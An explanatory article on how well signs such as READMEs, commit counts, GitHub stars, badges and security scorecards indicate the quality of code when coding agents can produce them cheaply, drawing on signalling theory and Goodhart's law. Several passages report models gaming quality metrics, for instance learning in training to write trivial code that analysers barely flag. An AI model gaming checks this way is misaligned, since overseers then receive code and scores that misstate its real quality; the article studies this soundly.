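# Proxy metrics for the quality of AI-generated code and repositories

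## What software quality is and what stands in for it

Software quality is how well a program does its job and how safely and easily people can change it afterwards. Measuring it directly takes a long time, so programmers have always judged unfamiliar software by features they can check in minutes, such as good documentation, a long history of changes, tidy code, and passing tests. A feature used this way is a proxy metric, or indicator. AI systems can now produce all of these features quickly, so it is uncertain how well these features still indicate quality.

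Willison (2026), a software engineer with 25 years' experience, described the problem in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*. He used to be fairly sure that a GitHub project's author had taken care over it if it had a hundred commits, a good README and automated tests. He can now produce a project with all of these in half an hour, and it looks identical to a careful one. He allows that it may be as good, but he cannot tell by looking, even when the project is his own.

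### How programmers write and change software

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also stores earlier versions. Each saved set of changes is a commit. Visitors to a repository usually see the README first, a file describing what the software does and how to install it. Someone who wants to change the project proposes the change by opening a pull request. The maintainers, the people responsible for the project, review it and merge it into the main version, ask for alterations or reject it.

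Two kinds of tools check code during development. An automated test runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test for an image-resizing program might request a picture 200 pixels wide and check the width of the output. A static analyser inspects code without running it. It lists rule violations, such as an unused variable or a password left in the source, or computes metrics such as function length. Many projects run both automatically on every proposed change.

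A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including code, to continue or answer the text a user supplies. Early coding assistants used such models to suggest the next few lines. A coding agent gives the model tools and lets it work over many steps with limited human direction. It reads and edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents now also open pull requests and review code in real projects. To compare models, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For code, the score is most often the share of tasks on which a model's solution passes the tests.

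The volume of this work grew very fast during 2026. GitHub's annual report on its own activity, *Octoverse* (2026), found that more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). About 110 million pull requests began this way in September. The figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and a person may have rewritten much of a draft before it was merged, so it does not mean that agents wrote 40% of the code. Scholarly estimates count projects instead. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) cites work that puts adoption of coding agents at close to 30% across GitHub and 76% in new projects.

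GitHub also recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. In GitHub's report, repositories created in 2026 with a configuration file for agents had on average eight times as many commits as those without, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Some of that gap may arise because people who configure an agent have larger plans for their projects. Even so, expectations formed before 2025 about what Willison's hundred commits usually mean come from a very different population of repositories.

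### Four components of quality

The usual reference for software quality is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition divides product quality into nine characteristics. The four that matter most for judging source code are functional suitability, maintainability, security and performance efficiency. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving code written by language models, uses the same four and ties each to something researchers can measure. It leaves out others, such as compatibility and reliability, because researchers can rarely measure them on a single function or repository.

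For the image resizer, functional suitability, or correctness, means returning a picture of the right size for every supported format, and researchers measure it with tests. Maintainability is how easily a programmer can understand and modify the code, for example to add a new format. Kadam includes naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation in maintainability, along with "code smells", patterns that suggest a deeper design problem. Security means that nobody can use a specially prepared image file to take over the server. Performance efficiency concerns running time and memory use, which researchers usually compare with those of a good reference solution.

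A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. Kadam collects a lot of evidence on this, much of it from older models. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, tasks in which a dangerous mistake was easy to make, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Liu and colleagues found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. On the efficiency benchmark EffiBench, GPT-4's code took on average about three times as long to run as the human reference solutions.

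Those numbers come from systems that nobody would choose today, and some of the gap has closed. When Kadam tested thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. But on SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents work in real repositories, frontier agents still produced code that worked but was insecure on about four tasks in ten, and anyone who checked only whether the feature worked would have accepted it.

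For this reason Kadam never adds the four qualities into one score, and counts an improvement in the others only if the code remains correct, so faster code that gives wrong answers doesn't qualify. Researchers rarely check for such trade-offs. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve.

### Why most of quality shows late

A newcomer can check in an afternoon whether the image resizer handles ordinary pictures. The rest of its quality becomes apparent only when something tests it. A fault in handling a rare format goes unnoticed until a user uploads such a file and reports the defect. A security hole does no harm until an attacker finds it and causes an incident. Code that is fast enough for ten pictures may be far too slow for ten thousand, which the owners discover when the service becomes popular.

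Maintainability takes longest to show, because it has no effect until somebody needs to change the program. Suppose the code has the rule for rounding pixel sizes in six places, because whoever wrote it copied the rule each time. The program works well. A year later the rule has to change, a programmer finds only five of the copies, and pictures in one part of the product start coming out one pixel short. The person who has to deal with the problem is often not the one who copied the code.

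Projects that adopted AI tools provide some evidence of this delay. Kadam cites a study that compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with other projects over the same period. Development speed rose sharply at first, but the gain faded. Static-analysis warnings and code complexity also rose, and they stayed elevated. Kadam also describes a study in which Liu and colleagues traced warnings to commits by AI tools across thousands of repositories. They found that a substantial share of the problems remained in the latest version of the code.

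Neither result measures how much trouble the code eventually causes. An unresolved warning may point to something harmless or to a problem nobody has run into yet, and a count of warnings doesn't distinguish the two. Telling them apart would require a record of which flagged lines caused failures and how long later changes to them took.

### Proxies and criterion measures

A record of that kind is a criterion measure, a slower but more direct measure that researchers can check a proxy against. Examples are the number of defects found in the year after release and the hours a programmer needs to make the next change. With a criterion measure, researchers can test whether a good README is a good sign by checking whether projects with better READMEs go on to have fewer defects, or take fewer hours to change, than similar projects with worse ones.

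Surface indicators are proxies that a reader can see without running the code or studying it closely, such as documentation, style and tidy file organization. Running tests takes a little more effort, but the result is still a proxy for correctness because the tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

Criterion measures are also imperfect. Defect counts depend on people using the software and reporting what goes wrong, so a library with no users will have no reported defects, whatever its quality. The same measure can be a proxy or a criterion, depending on the question. Analyser warnings are a proxy if the question is how much work the next change will take, but a researcher testing whether neat-looking code is really neat might reasonably use them as the criterion. A criterion should be closer to the quality in question than the indicator under test, and independent of that indicator.

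Everyone relies on proxies, including researchers. When Hora and Robbes wanted a sample of real, actively maintained projects, they took the 1,000 repositories with the most stars (a star is a user's public bookmark) among those with some activity in 2026 and at least 100 commits, the same figure as in Willison's example. Willison himself, in the newsletter where he doubted how much he could learn from a repository's appearance, also presented a small tool he had made for looking up commit counts. He made it because the count is one of the things he always checks in a new repository, and GitHub's mobile site hides it.

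### Who uses proxies, and for which decision

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the decision it has to support. Someone choosing a library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can use, normally decides whether to depend on it without reading the code. Willison gives the example of another team handing him an image-resizing service when he was a manager in large organisations. He would read the documentation, resize some images and start building on the service, looking into the repository only if something went wrong. Much of his confidence came from the team, which had a reputation to lose. He points out that a coding agent has no reputation, but admits that he has begun to treat agents' work in much the same way. He now gives more weight to whether somebody has used a piece of software than to its tests and documentation.

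A maintainer reviewing a pull request must decide whether to merge, send back or reject one change, and whoever merges it will probably have to maintain it. Hora and Robbes report that contributions written wholly or partly by AI have outgrown many projects' capacity to review them, so maintainers need a quick way to decide which ones deserve a close reading. The look of the code has become a doubtful guide. According to the contribution rules of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, language models without proper guidance easily produce pull requests that seem correct but have major flaws.

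Some projects have responded by asking about the contributor as well as the code. Hora and Robbes found rules on AI use in 118 of the 1,000 repositories they studied. Of these rules, 51% require contributors to disclose AI assistance, and 74% require a human who takes part in the work and is responsible for it. These counts do not show how well maintainers can enforce the rules.

Benchmark designers need a score that a computer can calculate for many solutions and that separates better models from worse ones. Pass rates did this well for years. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository tasks, the best system had reached 97% by 1 September 2026, as Kadam notes. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark that February because of growing contamination, meaning that test material had entered models' training data. A test suite that nearly every model passes can still catch a broken program,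 but it is almost useless for ranking models.

A developer training a model uses a metric differently, as a target. Training scores very large numbers of the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so any easy way of scoring well tends to spread. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Kadam's review found this with automated quality signals. Some techniques produced fixes that passed the analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some models learned during training to write trivial code, in which an analyser finds little to flag.

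An analyser that helps a maintainer, who can read each warning and decide whether it matters, may still be a poor basis for rewarding a model. The README is perhaps the best example. A clear one helps adopters even if an agent wrote it in a minute, because it explains how to install and call the library. It is nearly irrelevant to a maintainer deciding on a change to an image resizer's rounding rule. A developer who rewarded a model for good READMEs would get good READMEs, but would have no particular reason to expect better code.

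## Why an indicator loses information when it becomes cheap

Polished repositories like Willison's half-hour project can come about in two ways. A programmer may ask a coding agent for a small tool and get a README and tests without having thought about either. Another may know that strangers judge projects by their READMEs and tell the agent to write an impressive one. The results look the same to a visitor, but a remedy for one case may not work for the other. If companies kept secret which features they look for in a library, the second programmer wouldn't know what to ask for, but the first would still get a good README.

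The economic theory of signalling explains how an indicator can become uninformative even when nobody is trying to raise it, while Goodhart's law concerns indicators that people are trying to raise.

### Signals and what they cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn anything from a job applicant's education. The employer finds out how productive an applicant is only some time after hiring, much as a programmer learns how good a library is only after building on it. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit of it costs the more productive workers half a unit of money and effort and the others a full unit.

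Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a less productive worker y*, so that worker will not meet it if y* is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker y*/2, so that worker will meet it if y* is less than 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief that education indicates productivity is correct.

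Education would not work as a signal if a unit of it cost everyone the same. If that cost were 1, the less productive workers would skip the education only if the requirement was above 1 unit, and the more productive would meet it only if it was below 1, so no requirement could separate them. Spence's condition is therefore that a signal can separate good from bad only if it costs the bad more.

A good README probably used to take less work for a careful author than for a careless one. An author who had thought about how people would use the program could describe it in an hour. A careless author first had to find out what the program did with unusual inputs, and perhaps fix it. With a coding agent to write the README, both authors need to do equally little work.

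Lower costs alone would not have made the indicator lose this information. If agents had cut both authors' costs to a tenth, but the careless author's costs were still twice as high, Spence's inequalities would hold for any requirement between 10 and 20 units. Readers could then recover the information by requiring ten times as much. That is at least conceivable for the number of commits, but a README cannot get ten times better. Spence describes a similar difficulty when education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units cost too much even for the more productive workers, and one costs too little to set them apart.

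A signal can persist even when it conveys nothing. Suppose 80% of workers are less productive, and the employer pays 1 to anyone without the education and 1.2, the average value of a worker, to anyone with it. Everyone will get the education if it costs even the less productive workers less than 0.2. The employer then never meets an applicant without it, and so never learns whether such applicants are less productive. READMEs could become uninformative in the same way, with everybody supplying one because a missing README looks bad.

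An indicator can lose information this way without anyone trying to deceive. Spence points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and the same is true of people who let an agent write their documentation.

Some evidence about software still meets his condition, such as the regular use that Willison looks for, because using a bad tool for two weeks is much more unpleasant than using a good one. But a stranger often has only the author's word that the tool was used, and a false claim is as easy to make as a true one.

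### What polish tells a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much information is lost. Suppose careful authors built 200 of 1,000 repositories, and 80% of the careful projects look polished, compared with 5% of the careless ones. Then 160 careful and 40 careless projects look polished, so the probability that a polished project is careful is 160/200, or 0.80.

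Now suppose agents raise the rates to 95% for careful projects and 90% for careless ones. Then 190 careful projects and 720 careless ones look polished, so the probability that a polished-looking project is careful falls to 190/910, or 0.21. For a project picked at random, the probability is 0.20.

| | Careful projects | Polished, if careful | Polished, if careless | Careful, if polished | Careful, if unpolished |
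|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Polish is cheap | 20% | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Polish is cheap and care is common | 60% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% |

The numbers are invented, but the same fall happens whenever the ratio between the two rates of polish shrinks toward 1. Here the ratio starts at 16, which turns odds of 1 to 4 that the author is careful into odds of 4 to 1. It ends at about 1.06, which leaves the odds close to 1 to 4.

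The last row of the table covers the case where agents also help people build better software. If 60% of projects are careful, a polished one is careful with probability 0.61, so choosing libraries by their polish is barely better than choosing at random. Somebody who chose by polish would still be right much more often than before, because the base rate, the share of careful projects in the whole population, has risen. They might mistake this improvement for evidence that polish had become a good sign again.

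A lack of polish is still somewhat informative. It lowers the probability that a project was written with care from 20% to 11% when care is rare, and from 60% to 43% when care is common. But fewer than one project in ten lacks polish in either case, so checking for polish seldom helps anyone choose.

### Good reports that look like bad ones

Base rates can change quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes such a change in reports of suspected security vulnerabilities. Only a few months earlier, AI-generated reports to open source projects had been mostly "unwanted slop" that looked plausible but was wrong. Anyone could produce such a report by prompting a model, but maintainers needed a lot of time to disprove it.

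Mozilla had seen the same problem when it asked older models such as GPT-4 to read risky parts of Firefox, its web browser, and point out vulnerabilities. The models raised too many false alarms for this to be practical on a large scale. In 2026 Mozilla used more capable models and required the agent to build and run a test case that triggered the bug, which let the agent dismiss suspected bugs it could not reproduce.

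In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. The published examples include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one.

Fluent, plausible writing was therefore poor evidence of whether a bug was real in both periods, since it first accompanied false alarms and later real bugs. A maintainer who went from being unable to judge reports by their writing to assuming they were bad would have started rejecting good ones. The test case did distinguish real bugs from false alarms. It meets Spence's condition very well, because someone who has found a real bug can usually construct a test case that triggers it, while someone with an imaginary bug can't, however hard they try.

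Mozilla's figures are much weaker evidence about the average report from a stranger. Only 41 of the 423 bugs came from outside Mozilla, and most of the rest came from a system that its engineers had built and tuned for Firefox. Mozilla also counts fixes and doesn't give the share of reports that were wrong, so readers can't calculate a new base rate from its account. It rates most high-severity bugs by the kind of crash they cause, assuming that someone determined enough could exploit them, so a high rating doesn't mean that Mozilla had a working attack.

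### When somebody acts on the indicator

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" only when optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four ways this can happen.

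The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart. Suppose a team has an agent write fifty versions of an image resizer and keeps the one a reviewer scores highest. Each score reflects the quality of the code plus some error. The winner is probably better than average, but the reviewer probably also overrated it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

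Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people had observed it. Shorter functions are usually easier to follow, within the range of lengths programmers normally write. An agent told to make functions as short as possible might spread one calculation over forty two-line functions, and a reader would have to jump between them. In this example, the relationship was always curved but looked straight over the normal range. In other cases, a different process produces the extreme values. A repository in which a script saves a weather reading every ten minutes gains more than 50,000 commits a year, and its commit count no longer reflects how hard anyone worked. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats the extremal case as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change in behaviour is so sharp.

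Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the goal. Programmers who understand a problem well tend to write both good code and helpful comments. Telling an agent to add comments to a finished program doesn't improve the author's understanding of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training language models. If informative answers happen to be longer, a system that selects for length will get longer answers that are no better. The crudest method is to change the number directly, for instance by instructing an analyser to ignore a warning, which lowers the warning count by one but leaves the code as it was.

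In adversarial Goodhart, another party has its own aims and knows which measure people use. An attacker who wants programmers to install a malicious library will give it a good README and plenty of tests, because programmers look for those. Polish and malice may be unrelated across all libraries but become related among the ones people choose. Incentives can have a similar effect on people who started with no hostile aim. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a possibly legendary story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A company that paid programmers for every bug they fixed would give them a reason to write more bugs.

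*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes these categories, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The point about the regressional case seems right, because the relationship between marks and quality does not collapse when the team picks the top resizer out of fifty. The team's only mistake would be to take the winner's mark at face value. The size of that mistake is easy to calculate, and the calculation also shows when selecting by a proxy becomes harmful.

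### How far a high score overstates quality

Let V be the true quality of a piece of code, E the error in measuring it, and U = V + E the score that people see. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero, so that a score of zero is average. We want the expected quality of code with a particular score u, which statisticians write as E[V | U = u]. (The E before the brackets stands for "expected value" and has nothing to do with the error.)

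For normal variables the answer is a fixed fraction b of the score. To find b, split quality into a part that follows the score, bU, and a remainder, V − bU. The right b leaves a remainder that has no correlation with the score. Its covariance with U must therefore be zero, which gives

b = cov(V, U) / var(U).

Because the error is independent of quality, cov(V, U) is just var(V), and var(U) is var(V) + var(E). So

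E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, code with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, its variance becomes 4, and the expected quality for the same score falls to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. The chance that the code is below average rises from about 2% to 25%.

Even with the noisier measure, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so the team should choose the resizer with the highest score but expect lower quality than if the score were exact. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Applying it requires knowing how large the errors are, which means comparing scores with a criterion measure.

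### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors in software measurements can be enormous, which normally distributed errors rarely are. Suppose a new image resizer is scored by its speedup over the old one, and real improvements reach a factor of three at most. A version that returns a stored picture instead of resizing might appear a thousand times faster. Even a few such versions among the candidates will occupy the top of the ranking.

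A distribution has a heavy tail when huge values are rare but not negligible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how heavy tails affect selection by score. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. When quality has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, stricter selection first raises average quality and then lowers it, until the selected candidates are no better than a random draw. If quality has the heavier tail, the problem disappears, because a huge score then usually means that the code is very good.

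El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors follow a power law, a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 may become counterproductive once people select less than about the top half of candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. These estimates come from a simple model, and selection can be much stricter before it becomes counterproductive if quality also has a heavy tail. They still show why a high correlation in ordinary code is not enough to justify picking the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates.

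As long as errors are independent of quality, such selection can waste effort, but the selected code cannot be worse on average than a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without independence, in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, and stricter selection makes the expected result worse without limit. Code metrics can have errors of this kind. An empty file, for example, has no analyser warnings, complexity or duplicated lines, and takes almost no time to run. The trivial code that models learned to write in Kadam's review is a less extreme case.

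## Repository indicators: READMEs, commit histories, stars and activity counts

A visitor to a repository sees its README, commit count, stars and perhaps a row of badges before seeing any code. The author writes the README and makes the commits, other people give the stars, and outside services calculate many of the badges. With coding agents, authors can now produce READMEs and commits with almost no effort. Agents have had less effect on stars, which people could already buy.

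### READMEs and project documentation

Programmers often publish a library as a package in a registry, so that others can install it with one command. *What makes a good Node.js package?* (2021) asked developers who use Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, what they look at when assessing a package. It treated documentation as one of four kinds of evidence, along with the state of the repository, whether the software installs and runs, and activity on GitHub.

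There is much less evidence that good READMEs go with good code. A large study can easily measure how long a README is, but not whether it is accurate. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (2018), Trockman, Zhou and colleagues used the README's size in bytes as a background variable for nearly 300,000 packages, but acknowledged that this could miss differences in documentation quality. The belief that a good README indicates a careful author seems to have rested mainly on programmers' experience.

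People with a motive could always write a misleading README. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository whose README presented a blockchain application, but whose code stole cryptocurrency through a hidden call to a remote script. The visible warning was in an issue, a message that users can post on a repository, apparently written by a victim.

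Honest READMEs have also become less informative. Graham Dumpleton, who wrote several established Python tools, has published a testing library called Wrapture. Willison's page *71 posts tagged "agentic-engineering"* (2026) quotes a statement that an AI assistant wrote every line of its code and documentation under Dumpleton's direction. Dumpleton had worked on this kind of problem for years and knew what design he wanted, but a novice's README could look just as good, so a reader can judge the library better by who made it than by its README.

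A README is still useful as a list of claims to check. If its first example fails or calls a function that doesn't exist, the reader has found a problem with the project within five minutes.

### Commit counts

People took a long commit history to mean that somebody had kept working on a project and fixing its problems. But the number of commits always depended on habit too, since some programmers commit after every small edit and others combine a week's work into a single commit.

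In 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a program that emulates its online services on a programmer's own computer, so that tests can run without a paid account. Willison reports that a large swarm of agents wrote it and made 29,684 commits in the first three weeks, an average of about one a minute.

The emulator may be very good, but the number of commits is almost no evidence either way. Its quality could be tested by sending the same requests to the emulator and the real services and comparing the answers.

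Counts from different periods have also become hard to compare. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to company figures that Willison quotes. This roughly twelvefold increase does not imply that its engineers were taking proportionally more care.

A project's age is harder to fake than its number of commits, because using more agents cannot give a three-week-old program two years of use. But Git lets developers set the dates of their commits, so the date of a project's first release in a public registry is more reliable evidence of its age.

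### Stars and the market for them

A star takes one click, and some people give one only to thank the author. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that stars correlated only moderately with actual use and did not predict whether a project would last. Many programmers still rely on stars when choosing a package.

Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, users trade them on exchange sites, and at least one company has offered gifts for them. Some buyers want to impress investors or employers, while others want to get people to download malware. A batch costs the same for good and bad projects, so a purchased star fails Spence's condition.

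He and colleagues built a detector, StarScout, and ran it on the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars. It looks for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and does nothing else. A real newcomer might behave like this, so StarScout ignores the pattern unless a repository has at least 50 suspect stars.
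- **Lockstep.** At least 50 accounts and 10 repositories form a group in which every repository receives at least 25 stars from those accounts within 30 days. A merchant can make accounts look realistic, but delivering orders on time forces them to act together.

StarScout flagged about 1.06 million stars for low activity and 4.93 million for lockstep behavior, or 6.0 million in all. A repository's owner did not necessarily buy its flagged stars, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. He et al. therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 fake stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Fake stars also had to exceed 10% of all the stars it had ever received. These criteria left 18,617 repositories.

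To see how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues ran it on a known malware campaign, where it found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts. False positives are harder to count. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most of the suspected repositories were therefore probably illegitimate, but they may not all have bought stars, because GitHub also removes repositories for containing malware or pirated software.

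Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month. But one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had run a fake-star campaign, so somebody browsing newly popular projects would have seen many of them. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories had links to packages in a registry, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. A package with thousands of stars and no dependents therefore deserves suspicion.

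Buying stars seems to be a poor way to promote an honest project. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a similar rise in real stars, and the association for fake stars turned slightly negative after two months. He et al. caution that inexperienced maintainers may be more likely to buy stars and worse at attracting users. Malware authors don't need long-term growth, and about 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

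### Choosing training code by its stars

Developers of language models have tried using stars to select code for training. If popular projects contain better code, a model trained on them might write better code. *SantaCoder* (2023), from the open research collaboration BigCode, tested this along with other ways of filtering the data. Filtering by stars lowered performance on every benchmark and in every programming language tested.

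This is good evidence against using stars to choose training data, but weak evidence about the quality of popular code. A star filter also reduces the amount and variety of training code, which might make a model worse even if the remaining code were better.

Later descriptions of training data suggest that developers used other kinds of filter. In *StarCoder* (2023), the filters applied after near-duplicates were removed cut the Python code from 64.3 to 60.4 gigabytes and removed fewer than 1% of the Python files. A strict star threshold at that stage would have removed far more, since most public repositories have few stars or none.

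*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a newer language model that used part of the same data. It lists filters for near-duplicates, malicious code and unsupported languages, and rules specific to each language, but does not mention stars. Both papers concern the same family of datasets, so other developers may still filter by stars.

### Badges

A badge is a small image in a README, such as a green label with the words "build passing". Some badges come from a service that tests or analyses the project after every change. Others are fixed pictures that anyone can paste in, such as "PRs welcome".

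Trockman and colleagues distinguish assessment signals, which meet Spence's condition, from conventional signals, which have meaning only by custom and which anyone can display. They expected the difference to matter. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023), on the personal badges in GitHub profiles, defines assessment signals more strictly, as signals that only someone who has the quality can produce.

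Trockman and colleagues first surveyed people who work on packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry. Of 32 maintainers, 88% regarded badges in general as an indicator of quality, compared with 53% of 57 occasional contributors. The researchers then collected 294,941 npm packages in July 2017 and compared those with and without each kind of badge, using statistical models that accounted for other visible information, such as stars and the number of contributors.

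| Badge | What they measured | Packages with the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Build status, test coverage and similar | Whether the package has any tests | Odds 18 times as high |
| Build status, test coverage and similar | Size of the test suite, if there is one | 18% larger |
| Dependency checker | Whether all dependencies are up to date | Odds 27% higher |
| Version, licence and similar information | Whether all dependencies are up to date | Odds 17% higher |
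| Support chat | Time taken to close issues | 30% longer |

Badges that depend on an analysis were better indicators, as the theory predicts. However, the largest effect is partly true by construction, because a project without tests has little reason to display a test result. For the other qualities, badges added very little to what a visitor could already see. They raised the share of variation the model explained from 78.2% to 78.4% for the size of test suites, and from 17.3% to 17.4% for up-to-date dependencies.

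The criterion measures were also fairly indirect indicators of quality. A large test suite may catch few faults. A dependency abandoned years ago counts as up to date because it has no newer version. The study recorded which badges a project had but not their values, so a badge showing 20% coverage counted the same as one showing 95%.

Trockman and colleagues also followed projects for nine months before and after they added their first badge. Dependencies became much more up to date in the month a badge appeared, even if the badge had nothing to do with dependencies. The researchers suspect that maintainers often added badges during a general clean-up. If so, a badge was partly a sign that someone had recently tidied the project, but an agent can add one without doing that work.

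An agent can also write the tests, connect the testing service and display the result in one session. A current "build passing" badge is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a person thought about what could go wrong, though it is still good evidence that the project's automated checks succeed.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes a tool called Scorecard that examines a repository for signs of good security practice. It runs 18 checks, including checks for code review before merging, a file explaining how to report vulnerabilities, and recent activity by the maintainers. Each check is worth up to 10 points, and the overall score is an average that gives more weight to practices whose absence is riskier.

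*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Scorecard results with the vulnerabilities reported in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main Python registry. The individual checks explained at most 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities. Packages with higher total scores had slightly more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability per point.

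A likely reason is that popular packages have both better practices and more people looking for vulnerabilities in them. The packages in the sample had 72 million downloads on average, and the study did not adjust for popularity. Every sampled package also had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not show whether high scores help a project avoid vulnerabilities entirely.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, addressed several of these problems. They counted the known vulnerabilities still open in 146,951 npm repositories and their dependencies. They then matched projects with above-median scores to lower-scoring ones that were similar in downloads, size, age, developer activity and number of dependencies.

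In this comparison, high-scoring projects had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, against an average of 16.4. They also updated their dependencies sooner, though apparently by only half a day, against an average delay of 634 days. But they took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies that had known vulnerabilities, although a simpler regression had given the opposite result.

The result for open vulnerabilities is probably somewhat inflated. Scorecard checks for known unfixed vulnerabilities, and its total score seems to include that check. A project with many open vulnerabilities would then score lower by definition.

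Projects that did well on the code review check had more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams take this as a sign that reviewers find more of them. That may be right, but a high count could also mean that the code is insecure, so the count can't show whether review makes code safer.

Agents make some checks less reliable than others. An agent can write a security policy or add a licence in seconds. The activity check credits commits and replies from a project's members, and a scheduled agent can produce both through a member's account. The code review check can pass when the account that merges a change differs from the one that wrote it, so a solo developer may pass or fail depending on whether the agent has its own account. Checks on the software itself are more reliable because gaining points involves changing the software, for example by removing unreviewable binary files.

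### Issues, contributors and pull requests

CHAOSS, a project that standardises measurements of open source communities, defines metrics such as the number of new contributors and the time maintainers take to respond. Many of these metrics count events in a repository, and until recently most such events took a person some effort. He and colleagues found that the accounts behind fake stars rarely opened issues or pull requests or wrote comments, all of which were considerably harder to fake. Their data end in 2024, and agents can now do all three. Monthly merged pull requests on GitHub tripled in less than a year to 220 million, according to GitHub figures that Willison reports.

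One CHAOSS metric is the share of pull requests that a project accepts. A falling share used to suggest that maintainers were becoming less welcoming. But if a project receives 40 pull requests a month, of which 30 are worth merging, and agents then raise the total to 200, of which 40 are worth merging, the share accepted will fall from 75% to 20% even if maintainers merge every worthwhile request and reject only the rest.

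| | Received | Worth merging | Merged | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 30 | 30 | 75% |
| After, with careful review | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| After, with hardly any review | 200 | 40 | 180 | 90% |

In a hypothetical example, careful maintainers merge every good contribution, ten more than before, but the share of contributions they merge falls to 20%. If they stop being selective and merge nearly everything, the share rises to 90% and the project looks more welcoming than before.

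Response times have a similar problem. Maintainers who can answer ten issues a day seem negligent when a hundred arrive. A project can also cut its time to first response to seconds by having an agent reply to every issue immediately, before any maintainer has read it. The CHAOSS definition excludes replies from bots, but an agent posting through an ordinary user account is hard to recognise as a bot.

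A rise in new contributors used to mean that a project was attracting people, but now one person can run five agents with five accounts. CHAOSS also measures how few contributors account for half of a project's work, because a project that depends on one person is fragile. This metric cannot distinguish a project with an active sole maintainer from one where the maintainer left a year ago but their account still merges automatic updates, even though the second project is in much more danger.

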